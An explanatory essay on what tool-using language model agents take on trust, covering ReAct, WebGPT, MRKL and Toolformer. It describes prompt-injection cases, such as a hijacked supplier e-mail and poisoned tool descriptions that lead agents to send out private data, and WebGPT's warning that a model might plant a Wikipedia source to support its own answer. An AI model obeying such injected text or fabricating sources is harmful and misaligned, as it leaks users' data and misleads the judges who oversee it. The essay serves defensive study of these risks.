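# Trust assumptions in tool-using language model architectures

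## What a language model takes on trust when it calls a tool

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. Its developers train it on a large collection of documents that ends at some date, so the finished model has no information about this morning's exchange rate. The collection also doesn't include the contents of any particular person's mailbox. The model can only write text, so it can compose an e-mail but cannot send it.

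Tools give a language model information it lacks and let it do more than produce text. A tool is a function outside the model, such as a search engine or an e-mail sender, that a surrounding program can run when the model outputs a request for it. The usual example is the weather. In Google's *Function calling using the Gemini API*, a user asks what the weather was in Boston on October 17, 2024. The model may well be unable to answer, so the programmer writes a small function that fetches the answer from an external weather service. Anthropic's *How tool use works* adds the case for tools that act, since a model can describe sending an e-mail or updating a record but needs a tool to do it.

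The host is the program that runs the model and passes its requests to the tools. An agent is a model that the host lets call tools repeatedly until it finishes a task. Developers can write the tools themselves or connect to tools that other people run, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used open standard for offering tools to hosts. Either way, the agent's answers and actions depend on text from several authors, and the model has few ways to check any of it.

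### One call, step by step

A model's context is everything it reads before it produces its next words. Before the user asks anything, the host adds a description of each available tool to that context, giving the tool's name, a plain-language explanation of what it does and when to use it, and a list of the parameters it accepts. The host then adds the user's question. The model either answers or writes a structured request that names a tool and supplies values for its parameters. The host extracts the request from the model's output, runs the tool, adds the result to the same context and runs the model again. This cycle repeats until the model's output contains no tool request.

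Anthropic writes, "The model never runs anything on its own." It receives the tool's description and whatever the tool returns, but not the tool's code. The model therefore cannot distinguish a weather tool that consults a national forecasting service from one that makes up a plausible number, provided both return a temperature in the expected format. For some tools, the host's developer can see little more than the model can. For example, Anthropic runs web search on its own servers, and the developer sees only what comes back.

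Even a simple tool call involves many parties. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes a tool named get_weather, with the description "Retrieves current weather for the given location." When a user asks about the weather in Paris, the model writes a request for get_weather with Paris as the location. The host runs the request, and the tool returns a temperature of 25 and the unit C. The model then tells the user that it is 25 degrees in Paris.

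| Text | Who writes it | Who else could alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The host's developer | Anyone with access to the host's settings |
| Description of get_weather | The tool's author | Whoever runs the server that supplies the tool |
| Question about Paris | The user | The host, on the way to the model |
| Request for get_weather | The model | The host, before running it; indirectly, the author of any earlier text that steers the model |
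| Result: 25, C | The tool's code, from the weather service's data | The weather service, its data suppliers, anyone who controls the connection |
| Final answer | The model | The host, before showing it; indirectly, everyone above |

The host labels each message with a role, such as developer, user or tool, which gives the model some indication of where the text came from. But the label "tool" covers text from the weather service, the people who supply its data and anyone who has broken into either. The role also does not always show who wrote the text. OpenAI's software inserts tool descriptions into the system message, the block of standing instructions at the start of the context, even when a stranger wrote them. Anthropic's interface returns tool results in a user message, the same type of message that carries the user's own words. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the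 company's models should behave, allows developers to send "assistant" messages that the model never generated, so a model cannot be certain that it wrote the earlier messages attributed to it.

The table's row on the values a model fills in when it calls a tool is easy to overlook. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists the parts of a tool call whose origin a system should record: the tool, its parameter list, the values the model filled in, the result, and every later step that uses the result. It singles out the filled-in values because a sound tool becomes unsafe when they come from an untrusted source. A wrong value in a weather lookup does little harm, since the model only gets the temperature for the wrong city, but in a tool that sends money or mail, it can mean the wrong person receives it.

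### An assistant with four tools

The rest of this discussion uses the example of a hypothetical office assistant with a web search, a calculator, a mailbox reader and an e-mail sender. Its user asks for things like a summary of the morning's mail, or a reply giving a supplier a total in dollars.

These four tools do not need the same kind of trust. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026), which presents a defence for agents built for one specific use, sorts the tools of an example e-mail assistant by who controls the data. A tool that reads the user's own contacts or drafts is trusted retrieval, because the mail program manages that data itself. A tool that reads incoming mail is untrusted retrieval, because anyone can send a message. A tool that sends or deletes mail is an action tool, because it changes something outside the agent. By the same test, web search is untrusted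 retrieval. The calculator fits none of these groups well, because it fetches nothing and its answer depends only on its code and the numbers the model gives it.

A tool that reads a mailbox and a tool that sends e-mail each pose fairly little risk alone. Together they let a stranger put text into the context and let the agent send private information out, so this pairing recurs in discussions of agent security.

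Sequeira and colleagues are also unusually open about what their own design assumes. They assume that the host's code, the standing instructions, the tools' code, the underlying model and the user are all trustworthy at the start, and that nobody tampers with data crossing the network. They allow that outside data may cause the model to act against its user during a run. Reviewers can challenge these assumptions because they are written down, though other designers will make different ones.

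### Believing a result and obeying it

An agent can trust a tool in two ways, and either can fail without the other. It can accept the tool's output as true (trust as belief), or it can let that output determine the agent's actions (trust as authority).

Suppose a user asks an assistant to convert a 4,000-euro invoice to dollars. The web search returns a year-old exchange rate, the calculator multiplies correctly, and the assistant reports the wrong amount. The error comes from trusting the outdated rate, not from any instruction in the context to do something improper.

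Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize the morning's mail. One message comes from a real supplier's account that an intruder has taken over. It gives a correct delivery date, then instructs AI assistants to forward the last ten messages to an outside address, and the assistant does so. Every factual statement in the message may be true, and the assistant may have formed no false beliefs. Its mistake was to follow an instruction from someone with no authority over it, a failure that security researchers call prompt injection.

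AI companies ask their models to treat believing a tool's output and following instructions in it as separate decisions. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic's models should behave, says a model might reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool and be sceptical of an unreliable website. But it asks the model to treat instructions in any such material as information. OpenAI similarly gives tool outputs "no authority by default", though someone with authority can delegate some of it. For instance, a user who asks a coding assistant to add a feature implicitly wants it to follow the project's README file.

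*IH-Benchmark* (2026), a test of how models handle conflicting instructions, has a clearer example of delegation. A company may require its assistant to obey an authenticated permission checker before acting on a user's request. The assistant must then follow that tool's answer because the company delegated the authority to it in advance. A document that merely claims to contain an authoritative decision doesn't gain authority by arriving in a tool result.

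All of this describes intended behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its production models do not yet fully match the specification. It revised the specification in August 2026, but the changes it lists in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) do not mention tool outputs. Experiments are needed to establish what models actually do, and there is now some evidence on both kinds of trust.

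In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) planted a wrong colour code for a named item in a conversation, then asked Claude Opus 5 for the item's code. The model could pick one of three codes or abstain. No tool ran; the call and its result were part of a prepared history. The model gave the wrong code in 14 of 24 trials when it appeared in the tool result, but in none of 22 usable trials when it appeared in an earlier assistant message. Wrapping the result in extra fields, one of which marked it as unchecked, made no useful difference, and the model gave the wrong code in 15 of 24 trials. A repeat four days later found a smaller gap in the same direction, with 7 of 24 against 0 of 24.

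Bronder's third study is evidence against the idea that models find tool results especially credible. This time the user announced two records in advance, one in a tool result and one in ordinary text, and told the model to inspect both. The model adopted the wrong code in 57 of 60 trials when the tool result contained it and in 60 of 60 when the plain text did, so the tool packaging was not necessary. More likely, the model believed whatever the task presented as the record to consult, which is reasonable when there is nothing else to go on. In a separate run, Bronder supplied a reliable checking tool, and the model used it in all 144 conversations and adopted none of the 96 wrong codes. That run also changed the wording of the task, so the checker may not account for the whole improvement. These results come from one model on one artificial task, and the percentages will not carry over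 to web searches about exchange rates. But they do show that a model can adopt a false belief without being commanded to.

In *Same Payload, Different Channel*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) placed the same malicious instructions in the user's message, a tool's description or a tool's result. They tested ten open-weight models (models whose trained parameters are published). In the five whose makers advertise training for tool use, the attack success rate (the share of test attacks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted) was 53.3% for instructions in a description and 6.7% for instructions in a result. Nine of the ten models were more vulnerable to instructions in a description than in a result. Syed and Yasaei conclude that models treat descriptions as instructions and results as data. The models they tested are a generation or more behind the best current ones, so the exact rates have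 probably changed. But greater vulnerability to descriptions makes sense given where the host puts them, and it means that the text a developer is likely to read once, at installation, may have the most power over the agent.

Both kinds of trust can lead an agent to misuse its permissions. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on agent security, divides an agent's run into belief, intention and permission. Tool results keep changing what the agent believes, and its beliefs shape its plans, but its permissions typically stay as they were set at the start. An agent with permission to read mail can use it to summarise meeting notes or to find password-reset links, so a false belief can do as much harm as an illicit command. Suppose the user asks the office assistant to send a colleague the bank details from a supplier's latest message, which is forged. The assistant follows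 no hidden instruction, but it still sends the colleague the thief's account number.

### Five assumptions

A host that runs a tool and hands the result to the model is relying on five things at once:

1. The description is honest.
2. The agent picks the right tool.
3. The result is true.
4. The result carries no commands.
5. The tool stays as it was when someone approved it.

The first assumption affects more than the tool being called, because the model reads every available description each time it chooses a step, including those of tools it never calls. *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a banking agent with a backup tool. An attacker has left the tool's code unchanged but altered its description to include an instruction to e-mail the account information to an outside address before any transfer. When the user asks for a transfer, the model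 adds the e-mail step without ever running the backup tool. In the office assistant, a dishonest description of the calculator could misdirect the e-mail sender in the same way.

The second assumption is that the router, which is often the model itself, chooses the right tool for each request. If a user asks when Thursday's meeting starts and the assistant searches the web instead of the mailbox, it may return the correct start time of someone else's meeting.

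The fourth condition, taken literally, is often false in ordinary work, because README files are full of instructions that users want coding agents to follow. The host really needs an agent that does not act on unauthorised commands. The fifth condition matters because a tool stays in use for months after approval, and one that met every other condition when reviewed may meet none of them after an update.

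Any of the five assumptions can fail through honest error or through attack. A maintainer who switches a weather tool from Celsius to Fahrenheit and forgets to update the description breaks the fifth assumption by accident. A new owner who adds code that copies users' data breaks it deliberately. The difference matters when choosing a safeguard. Comparing two independent weather services catches most honest mistakes, because the two will seldom make the same one on the same day, but an attacker who knows about the comparison will try to corrupt both. A tool's past error rate is a decent guide to its future errors but a poor guide to attacks, because an attacker can wait until there is something worth stealing.

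OpenAI warns of "malicious or accidental instructions" in text that users paste into a conversation. The host sometimes cannot tell which kind it has received, and does not need to. Accidental instructions are common in ordinary email. Suppose a manager writes to the user, "Please forward this to the whole team," and the user asks the assistant only for a summary. If the assistant forwards the message, it makes the same mistake as one that obeys an attacker. When an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects, OpenAI advises asking first, which works whoever wrote the instruction.

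## Loops that alternate reasoning with tool calls

Most requests to an office assistant take more than one tool call. To send a supplier a total in dollars, the assistant has to find the invoice in the mailbox, look up an exchange rate, convert the total and write the e-mail. It can't plan every step in advance, because the invoice may turn out to be in pounds, or there may be two invoices. It has to read each result before choosing the next call, so a mistake in an early result can make all the later steps wrong.

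*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the usual design for these loops, in which a language model alternates between writing out its reasoning and calling tools. Earlier work had mostly kept the two apart. In chain-of-thought prompting, a model reasons step by step from memory and cannot look anything up, so one invented fact can carry through to the answer. Other systems let a model act but did not let it reason in writing between actions.

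### Thought, action, result

In a ReAct loop, the model first writes a thought, a short passage of reasoning about what it knows and what it still needs. It then writes an action, a tool call. Once the result is in its context, it writes the next thought. The loop ends when the model issues a special action containing its answer.

Yao and colleagues state this formally. At step t the agent receives an observation oₜ, such as a tool result, and takes an action aₜ from the set A of actions the tools allow. Its context is everything so far:

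cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

The policy π(aₜ | cₜ), here the language model itself, gives the probability of each action aₜ in context cₜ. ReAct enlarges the set of actions from A to Â = A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. An action âₜ from L is called a thought. A thought changes nothing outside the model and returns no observation, so the next context is the old one with the thought added, cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ).

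This notation has no symbol for who wrote an observation. Text from an encyclopedia or a stranger goes into the same sequence as the model's own last thought, and the next action depends on all of it.

For question answering, the model had three actions for working with Wikipedia. The action search[entity] returns the first five sentences of the page with that name, or five similar names if no such page exists. The action lookup[string] returns the next sentence on the page that contains the string, like the "find" command in a browser. The action finish[answer] ends the task.

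One of the worked examples asks for the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny extends into. (An orogeny is an episode of mountain building.) It runs as follows:

1. The first thought is a plan: find the area, then find its elevation range. The action search[Colorado orogeny] returns a definition that doesn't mention an eastern sector.
2. The second thought notes the gap. The action lookup[eastern sector] returns a sentence saying that the sector extends into the High Plains.
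3. The third thought moves on to the elevation of the High Plains. The action search[High Plains] returns a notice that the name refers to two distinct regions.
4. The fourth thought picks the American one. The action search[High Plains (United States)] returns a passage saying that the plains rise from around 1,800 to 7,000 feet.
5. The fifth thought recognises this as the answer, and finish[1,800 to 7,000 ft] ends the task.

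A person wrote this example, and the model read it and five others like it before each question. The loop is useful here because no plan made at the start would have included the fourth step. But each step also relies on the one before. If the sentence in step 2 had named the wrong region, every later search could have returned accurate facts about the wrong place.

The fourth thought also uses a fact that no tool returned, that Colorado is in the United States. Yao and colleagues say an advantage of the design is that people can readily tell the model's own knowledge from what it retrieved. This is easy in a transcript of five short steps, but harder when the model has read twenty web pages and its thoughts paraphrase them.

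### What the tool added in 2022

Yao and colleagues tested the loop on two benchmarks, HotpotQA and FEVER. HotpotQA questions require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, and an answer counts only if it matches the reference answer exactly. In FEVER, the model must label claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. They used PaLM-540B, a Google model that has since been withdrawn, so the scores are of historical interest only.

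| Method | HotpotQA (% exact match) | FEVER (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Reason from memory | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Reason from memory 21 times, take the majority answer | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Call tools without writing thoughts | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| ReAct, then memory if it reaches no answer | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Memory, then ReAct if the answers disagree | 34.2 | 64.6 |
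| Best system trained for the task | 67.5 | 89.5 |

Access to Wikipedia helped the model on FEVER, where a true and a false claim can differ by one detail. On HotpotQA, the model with Wikipedia did slightly worse than the same model reasoning from memory. Combining the two methods gave the best scores on both benchmarks.

The combinations were early rules for when to rely on a tool. In one, the model answered from memory many times and turned to Wikipedia only if no answer came up at least half the time. This saves tool calls, but it treats consistent answers as a sign that the model is right. If the model consistently misremembers a fact, it never looks it up.

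To find out why ReAct and reasoning from memory failed, Yao and colleagues read 200 HotpotQA transcripts, 50 with right answers and 50 with wrong ones from each method. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures from memory and none of the ReAct failures. Reasoning errors accounted for 47% of the ReAct failures, and the model often kept repeating the same thoughts and actions. Another 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful, after which the model had trouble recovering. In the remaining 29%, the answer was right but didn't match the reference wording.

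Some right answers had bad support too. The reviewers found invented facts or reasoning behind 6% of ReAct's correct answers, compared with 14% for reasoning from memory. In one case, the model had to say which board game came out first, San Marco or About Time. Its search for San Marco returned a district of Venice, and its search for About Time found no page. The model then wrote that About Time was a 2013 film and concluded that San Marco came first. That answer was correct, so checking only the final answer would not have revealed that the model had compared a district with a film.

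The reviewers had a category for searches that returned too little, but none for searches that returned a clear, relevant and false sentence. Yao and colleagues call ReAct's transcripts more "grounded, fact-driven, and trustworthy" because the model had an outside source. Grounded here means that a statement can be traced to retrieved text, so a statement that repeats an error from that text still counts as grounded. Later researchers planted false results to see what models do with them, and those experiments belong with the methods for checking results.

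The outside source was sometimes better than the answer key. One HotpotQA question asked about the size of a hotel that had grown since the answer was written. Of the four methods compared on this question, only ReAct found the current figure.

### What a small Wikipedia interface let its authors assume

The design of ReAct's interface almost guaranteed that most of the five assumptions a host makes about a tool would hold. Yao and colleagues wrote the three actions themselves, so nobody had a chance to describe them dishonestly or change them after approval. The results were very short passages from an encyclopedia whose volunteers correct many of its errors. Such short passages left little room for hidden instructions, and in 2022 few people had any reason to write instructions for a language model into an encyclopedia article. Only the choice of action and search term was really tested,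 and the recorded errors occurred there.

Yao and colleagues deliberately made the interface weak. They say that existing retrieval systems were much better at finding passages, but that they wanted to make the model reason its way to the right page as a person would. The weakness also worked as a safety measure, though they don't present it as one, because a tool that returns at most five sentences at a time gives outsiders very little influence over the context.

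In their ethics statement, they do warn that connecting a model to outside environments could lead it to look up inappropriate or private information, or to take harmful actions. They therefore limited their experiments to particular sites without private information and left out dangerous actions. The model could not edit Wikipedia or really buy anything from WebShop, a simulated online shop used in another test.

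That statement covers only harm the model might do to the outside world, not harm that outside text might do to the model. Yet the conditions for the second kind of harm already existed in WebShop, where the agent chose products by reading titles and descriptions taken from Amazon. Sellers have an interest in what shoppers pick. The experiment measured whether the agent met the shopper's requirements, and the statement doesn't mention that a seller might write a description to fool the agent.

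Yao and colleagues also showed that a person could steer the agent by editing its thoughts. In one household game, someone deleted an invented sentence from one thought and added hints to another, and the agent, which had been failing, then succeeded. They rightly present this as a form of human control. It works because the model continues from whatever thoughts are in its context, so it would work equally well for an intruder who could edit the transcript.

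### Whether the reasoning does the work

ReAct made its clearest gains on tasks that require many actions. In ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, an agent types commands to move and handle objects so that it can complete tasks such as putting a clean knife on a countertop. With its best prompt, ReAct completed 71% of the games, compared with 45% for the best prompt without thoughts. In WebShop, it bought a product meeting every requirement 40% of the time, compared with 30.1% without thoughts.

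Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) of Arizona State University doubted that the thoughts explained these gains. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, they noted that the ALFWorld agent always read two worked examples of the kind of task it was about to attempt. They varied the examples and kept the game the same. The final version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), added WebShop and more models.

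In one variation, they moved all the reasoning in the examples to the beginning, so it no longer alternated with actions. In another, they replaced the thoughts with an empty phrase about taking a deep breath and working step by step. In a third, both examples showed a different kind of household task from the one the model had to complete. The table gives the percentage of ALFWorld games each model completed.

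| Model | No thoughts | ReAct | Reasoning all at the start | Empty thoughts | Examples of another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.3 | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44 | 50.7 | 61.9 | 41 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 70.0 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 36.6 | 3.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 56.6 | 50 | 30 | 6.6 |

The last column is the strongest evidence in the critique, because it shows every model failing almost every task. Smaller changes also hurt performance. When the examples used synonyms for household objects, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet", GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 27.6% to 1.6%, although GPT-3.5 Instruct barely changed. When the examples showed how to put away one object and the task was to put away two, GPT-3.5 Instruct fell from 52% to 9%. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that the models were imitating close examples, and that neither the content of the thoughts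 nor their position between actions explains ReAct's success.

The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. Claude 3 Opus's successes fell by almost half when the thoughts were empty, which is roughly what ReAct would have predicted. The GPT-4 and Claude figures come from only 60 games each, so differences of ten points may be noise.

The tests also measured whether a model could write commands in the exact format required. GPT-4o scored zero in every version of ALFWorld, with or without thoughts, because it wrapped its commands in explanations that the game could not read. Bhambri and colleagues held it to the same format as the other models. The agent also learned which commands the game accepts mainly from the worked examples, so an agent that plans well may still fail if it has never seen the command for cleaning a knife.

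The critique doesn't address ReAct's question-answering results, since neither version tests HotpotQA or FEVER. The ReAct team seems not to have published a reply, but Shunyu Yao, the paper's first author, later built tau-bench, a test of agents in settings such as retail. *Shunyu Yao Taught Agents to Reason*, a newsletter article from the software vendor TinyFish, reports that the test checks whether the database ends up in the right state and ignores the agent's written reasoning. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but under 25% when it had to succeed in all of eight attempts. Tau-bench doesn't answer the critique, but its scoring reflects the same reluctance to judge an agent by its transcript.

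A reviewer should treat a sensible thought before a tool call as only weak evidence that the call is sensible. Bhambri and colleagues found that 40% of the actions GPT-3.5 Instruct took immediately after a thought were invalid, as were 80% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Current models make far fewer mistakes of this kind, but the host still has to inspect each call to determine whether it is safe.

### A browser with human judges

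Training an agent's behaviour into the model is an alternative to relying so heavily on a few examples in its prompt. In *WebGPT*, a year before ReAct, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to answer long questions using a text-only browser on the open web. The model could search Bing, follow a link, scroll, find text on a page or quote a passage. Each quotation went into a list with the title and domain of its page. When the browsing ended, the model wrote its answer from the question and the collected quotations.

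WebGPT's training started with about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser. The researchers then collected about 21,500 comparisons, in which people chose the better of two answers, and trained a second model to predict these choices. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one that the second model scored highest. Judges preferred its answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted answers on Reddit, where most of the questions came from, 69% of the time.

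Nakano and colleagues asked the judges whether each claim was supported by a reliable reference or was common knowledge. They did not ask them to establish whether the answers were true, because they thought independent research would be too difficult and subjective. The judges also rated how trustworthy the references were, but the training used only their overall preference. The user therefore relies on the model, whose training relied on the judges, who relied on quotations that the model had selected.

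Nakano and colleagues recognized that their procedure rewards a model for picking references that judges will find convincing, even if these misrepresent the evidence as a whole. They expected the problem to get worse with more capable models and more subjective questions.

Nakano and colleagues also report that WebGPT sometimes quoted highly unreliable sources. On a test question about whether a person who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed, GPT-3 without the browser declined to comment, but WebGPT falsely answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. WebGPT was still more truthful than GPT-3 over the whole test, with true answers to 75% of the questions, but its citations made its false answers look more authoritative too. Nakano and colleagues warned that users might therefore rely on it too much.

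They also warned about live access to the web. A model that can fill in forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer, and training would reinforce this behavior if the model ever happened to try it. They kept the risk low by letting the model only search Bing and follow existing links. They argued that more capable models should require stronger evidence that live access is safe, even during training.

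Two details of the design limited what a web page could do to the model, whether or not the researchers intended it. They marked links with rare bracket characters and replaced those characters in a page's own text, so a page could not forge a link. The model also started each step with a fresh context containing only a summary of its progress and the part of the page it was viewing. Text from a bad page therefore disappeared when the model moved on, unless the model had quoted it, whereas a ReAct loop keeps all earlier text in the context.

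### From written examples to trained tool calling

Yao and colleagues found that training suited the loop better than prompting. They trained smaller versions of PaLM on 3,000 ReAct transcripts that ended in correct answers. On these small models, ReAct was the worst of the four methods they compared before training and the best afterwards. A trained model with 8 billion parameters beat a 62-billion-parameter model prompted with any of the four methods. Their explanation is that training on bare answers teaches a model to memorise facts, some of them wrong, while training on transcripts teaches it how to look facts up.

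However, selecting transcripts by their final answers would let the San Marco transcript through. A model trained this way learns from whatever led to a right answer, including luck and bad sources, as does any model whose training rewards only the outcome.

Developers of current models have taken training much further. They train a model to produce structured tool requests, and the host supplies descriptions of the tools where ReAct supplied worked examples. The model can reason before a call and again after reading the result without being shown how in the prompt. Developers can also switch reasoning on or off. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026), for instance, tests models both ways under the same standing instructions. Worked examples are now optional, and that study uses between zero and two.

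This change addresses much of the Arizona critique. A developer no longer needs a matching example for every kind of task, and an explanation written next to a command no longer breaks it, because the request has its own place in the model's output. But the change also alters what a developer has to trust. ReAct taught the model to use its tools through written text that anyone could read. Now some of that teaching happens in training, where a host's developer can't inspect it, and the rest comes from tool descriptions. A stranger may have written those descriptions, so it is worrying that Syed and Yasaei found models trained for tool use much more likely to obey malicious instructions in a description than in a result.

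The transcript has also become less complete. ReAct's thoughts were all ordinary text in the context, but some providers now show developers only a summary of the model's reasoning. A reviewer may therefore see every call and result but not the full text that connects them.

### The same loop on the open web

The loop also works on the open web, where an agent still benefits from reading one result before choosing the next call and from current information that its training lacks. However, the open web lacks most of what made the Wikipedia version safe.

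ReAct's search failures were easy to see because the tool returned nothing or a list of similar names, and the model could then try another term. A web search returns something for almost any query, so a failed search can look like a successful one. If a small supplier has never published its delivery terms, an assistant searching for them may well find those of another company with a similar name.

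The results are also longer, and the people who write them have different motives. Anyone can publish a web page, which can run to thousands of words, and any part of it may be addressed to the agent. Nakano and colleagues worried that a model might plant a source to support its own answer, but an outsider can much more easily plant one for the model to find.

The assumption a developer can control most is that the agent can only read. It held for ReAct on Wikipedia because the only actions were search, lookup and finish. A web search tool may be just as limited, but the office assistant can also send e-mail in the same loop. Even a search query can reveal private information to whoever runs the search engine.

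Suppose a user asks the assistant to find the address of a supplier's accounts department and send it the signed contract. A search returns a fraudster's copy of the supplier's site, which lists an accounts address. The assistant reasons that it has found the address and now needs to send the contract, and it does so. Each step follows from the last, as in the Colorado example, but nothing in the loop required the assistant to check who published the page.

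The host runs every tool call in the loop, so it handles each request before a tool carries it out and each result before the model reads it. At either point, the host can stop to check a source, remove text or ask the user. ReAct had little need for such checks because its tools could only look things up in an encyclopedia. Most of the safeguards available for tools that use the open web work at one of these two points.

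## Routers that choose among many tools

A loop like ReAct's suits the office assistant's four tools, because the host can put all four descriptions in the context and let the model choose at each step. A large company's assistant might have hundreds of tools. Their descriptions take up space in the context and make the choice harder. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (Dai, Sun and Tao, 2026) reports that tool selection accuracy fell from 81.7% with 10 tools to 62.5% with 40.

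Designers have handled larger collections of tools by training a separate router, training the model itself to choose, or searching a catalogue for a shortlist. These methods differ in whose text influences the choice, and therefore in who can corrupt it.

The router's choice matters even between tools that do the same job. Suppose the assistant has two e-mail senders, one from the company's mail provider and one from a stranger. Both may deliver the message and return "message sent", but using the stranger's tool gives the stranger the full text, and the tool could keep a copy.

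### MRKL's router and expert modules

*MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022) describes a design from AI21 Labs called Modular Reasoning, Knowledge and Language (MRKL). A MRKL system has a set of expert modules and a router, a specialised neural network that sends each request to the module best able to answer it. Some modules are language models, and others are ordinary programs, such as a calculator, a currency converter or a database query. A module's output can go to the user or to another module. If a request fits no module, it goes to a general-purpose language model.

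They had several reasons for adding modules instead of training a bigger model. A model lacks current and private data, such as share prices and a company's client list. The models of 2022 were also poor at arithmetic. They added two-digit numbers well but produced nonsense for four-digit ones, though current models do far better. Training a model on one new task tended to damage its performance on others, and running a separate large model for every task was too expensive. With modules, a developer who adds a currency converter retrains only the router.

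Once the router has picked the calculator, it has to turn free text into input that the calculator accepts. This can be difficult because a phrase like "I lost one ball" describes subtraction without naming it. Karpas and colleagues tested this step on simple arithmetic. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to extract the numbers and the operation from a question, and a calculator then computed the answer, so every wrong answer was an extraction error.

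In the first experiment, the training questions contained only single-digit numbers. The system then added numbers of up to nine digits without a mistake, and its worst score for multiplication was 98%. GPT-3, which computed the answers itself, got 80.4% of three-digit additions right, 25.5% of four-digit ones and 9.3% of five-digit ones.

The system had more difficulty with the wording of questions than with the size of the numbers. After training on numerals, it answered only 15.6% of questions correctly when the numbers were written as words, though training on words generalized almost perfectly to numerals. Training on questions with one operation also generalized to most questions with two, but accuracy was 1% on questions that required adding one number to the product of two others.

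Karpas and colleagues consider it an advantage that a MRKL system can justify an answer by citing the calculator. The errors they report show that this justification can mean little, because a calculator computes correctly even when it receives the wrong sum. A reviewer needs to see the extracted numbers and operation as well as the name of the module.

The experiment did not test whether the router picks the right module. Karpas and colleagues left that for a separate discussion. They assume that whoever builds the system chooses and connects every module. They promise that a new module will not harm the existing ones, which is reasonable for a calculator but not for a module whose supplier wants to attract requests meant for other modules. They don't discuss such suppliers, but their design offers some protection against them because a new module gets no requests until the builder retrains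 the router to use it.

### Toolformer's test of a useful call

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, did without a separate router and trained a language model to decide when to call a tool. They used GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, and gave it a question-answering system, a Wikipedia search, a calculator, a calendar and a translator. People wrote only a handful of examples for each tool. The model produced the rest of its training data from ordinary web text, as follows:

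1. The model reads the examples and a passage of web text, and proposes tool calls at places in the passage where one might help. By default, it proposes up to five calls at each of up to five places.
2. A program runs every proposed call and records the result.
3. A filter keeps the calls whose results make the following text easier to predict.
4. The researchers insert the surviving calls and results into the passages and train the model on them.

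The filter measures how well the model predicts the text after the call. Suppose a passage consists of the tokens (words or pieces of words) x₁, …, xₙ, and the call comes just before token xᵢ. The loss is

Lᵢ(z) = −Σⱼ wⱼ₋ᵢ · log p(xⱼ | z, x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁), summed from j = i to n

Here z is any extra text placed before the passage, and p is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. A low loss means the model gave the text a high probability. The weights w are 1/3, 4/15, 1/5, 2/15 and 1/15 for the first five tokens after the call and zero after that, so a result lowers the loss only if it helps the model predict those five tokens.

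Let L⁺ be the loss when z contains the call and its result. Let L⁻ be the loss with no call or the loss with a call but no result, whichever is lower. The filter keeps the call if

L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

The threshold τ is 1.0 by default. For the calculator and translator, which yielded few examples, it is 0.5.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a web page says a bridge opened in 1931, when it actually opened in 1932. Just before the date, the model proposes a call to the question-answering tool with the query "When did the bridge open?" For simplicity, assume that the date is a single token and that the call doesn't change the probability of any other token. The rest of the loss then cancels out, leaving −(1/3) ln p, where p is the probability of the date token.

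| Text placed before the passage | Probability of "1931" | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 1.304 |
| The call without a result | 0.015 | 1.400 |
| The call with the false result 1931 | 0.80 | 0.074 |
| The call with the true result 1932 | 0.01 | 1.535 |

L⁻ is 1.304, the lower of the first two losses. If the tool returns 1931, the loss falls by 1.230 and the filter keeps the call. If the tool returns 1932, the loss rises by 0.231 and the filter discards it. The false answer, 1931, goes into the training data because the page contains the same error.

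The filter therefore favors results that predict the text, whether or not they are true. Such results are often true, since most pages about a bridge probably give the right year and independent mistakes seldom match. But a tool that draws on the same web pages as the training text will share their mistakes, and the filter can't detect them.

The threshold is also high, since a result in this example must make the date about 20 times as probable (e³ ≈ 20.1) to pass. No result can do that if the model already gives the right date a probability above 5%. The filter therefore favours calls for facts the model doesn't already know, which is a sensible habit to teach.

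Some of the real calls show that better prediction is only a rough sign of usefulness. On a page with a slogan about catching a "fast train to success", the model proposed a Wikipedia search that returned an irrelevant passage about a hit song called "Fast Train". This result lowered the loss by 0.92, just short of the threshold, while a calendar call that the researchers judged useful lowered it by only 0.33. They suggest that a few bad calls in the training data may help by teaching the model not to follow every result blindly, which is plausible, but they didn't measure the effect.

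The trained model did much better with its tools than without them. On T-REx, a test of completing factual statements, it scored 53.5%, compared with 34.9% with tool calls disabled and 39.8% for GPT-3, a model about 25 times larger. On ASDiv, a set of maths problems, it scored 40.4% with tools and 14.8% without. Wikipedia search helped less, partly because the model could not rephrase a failed search.

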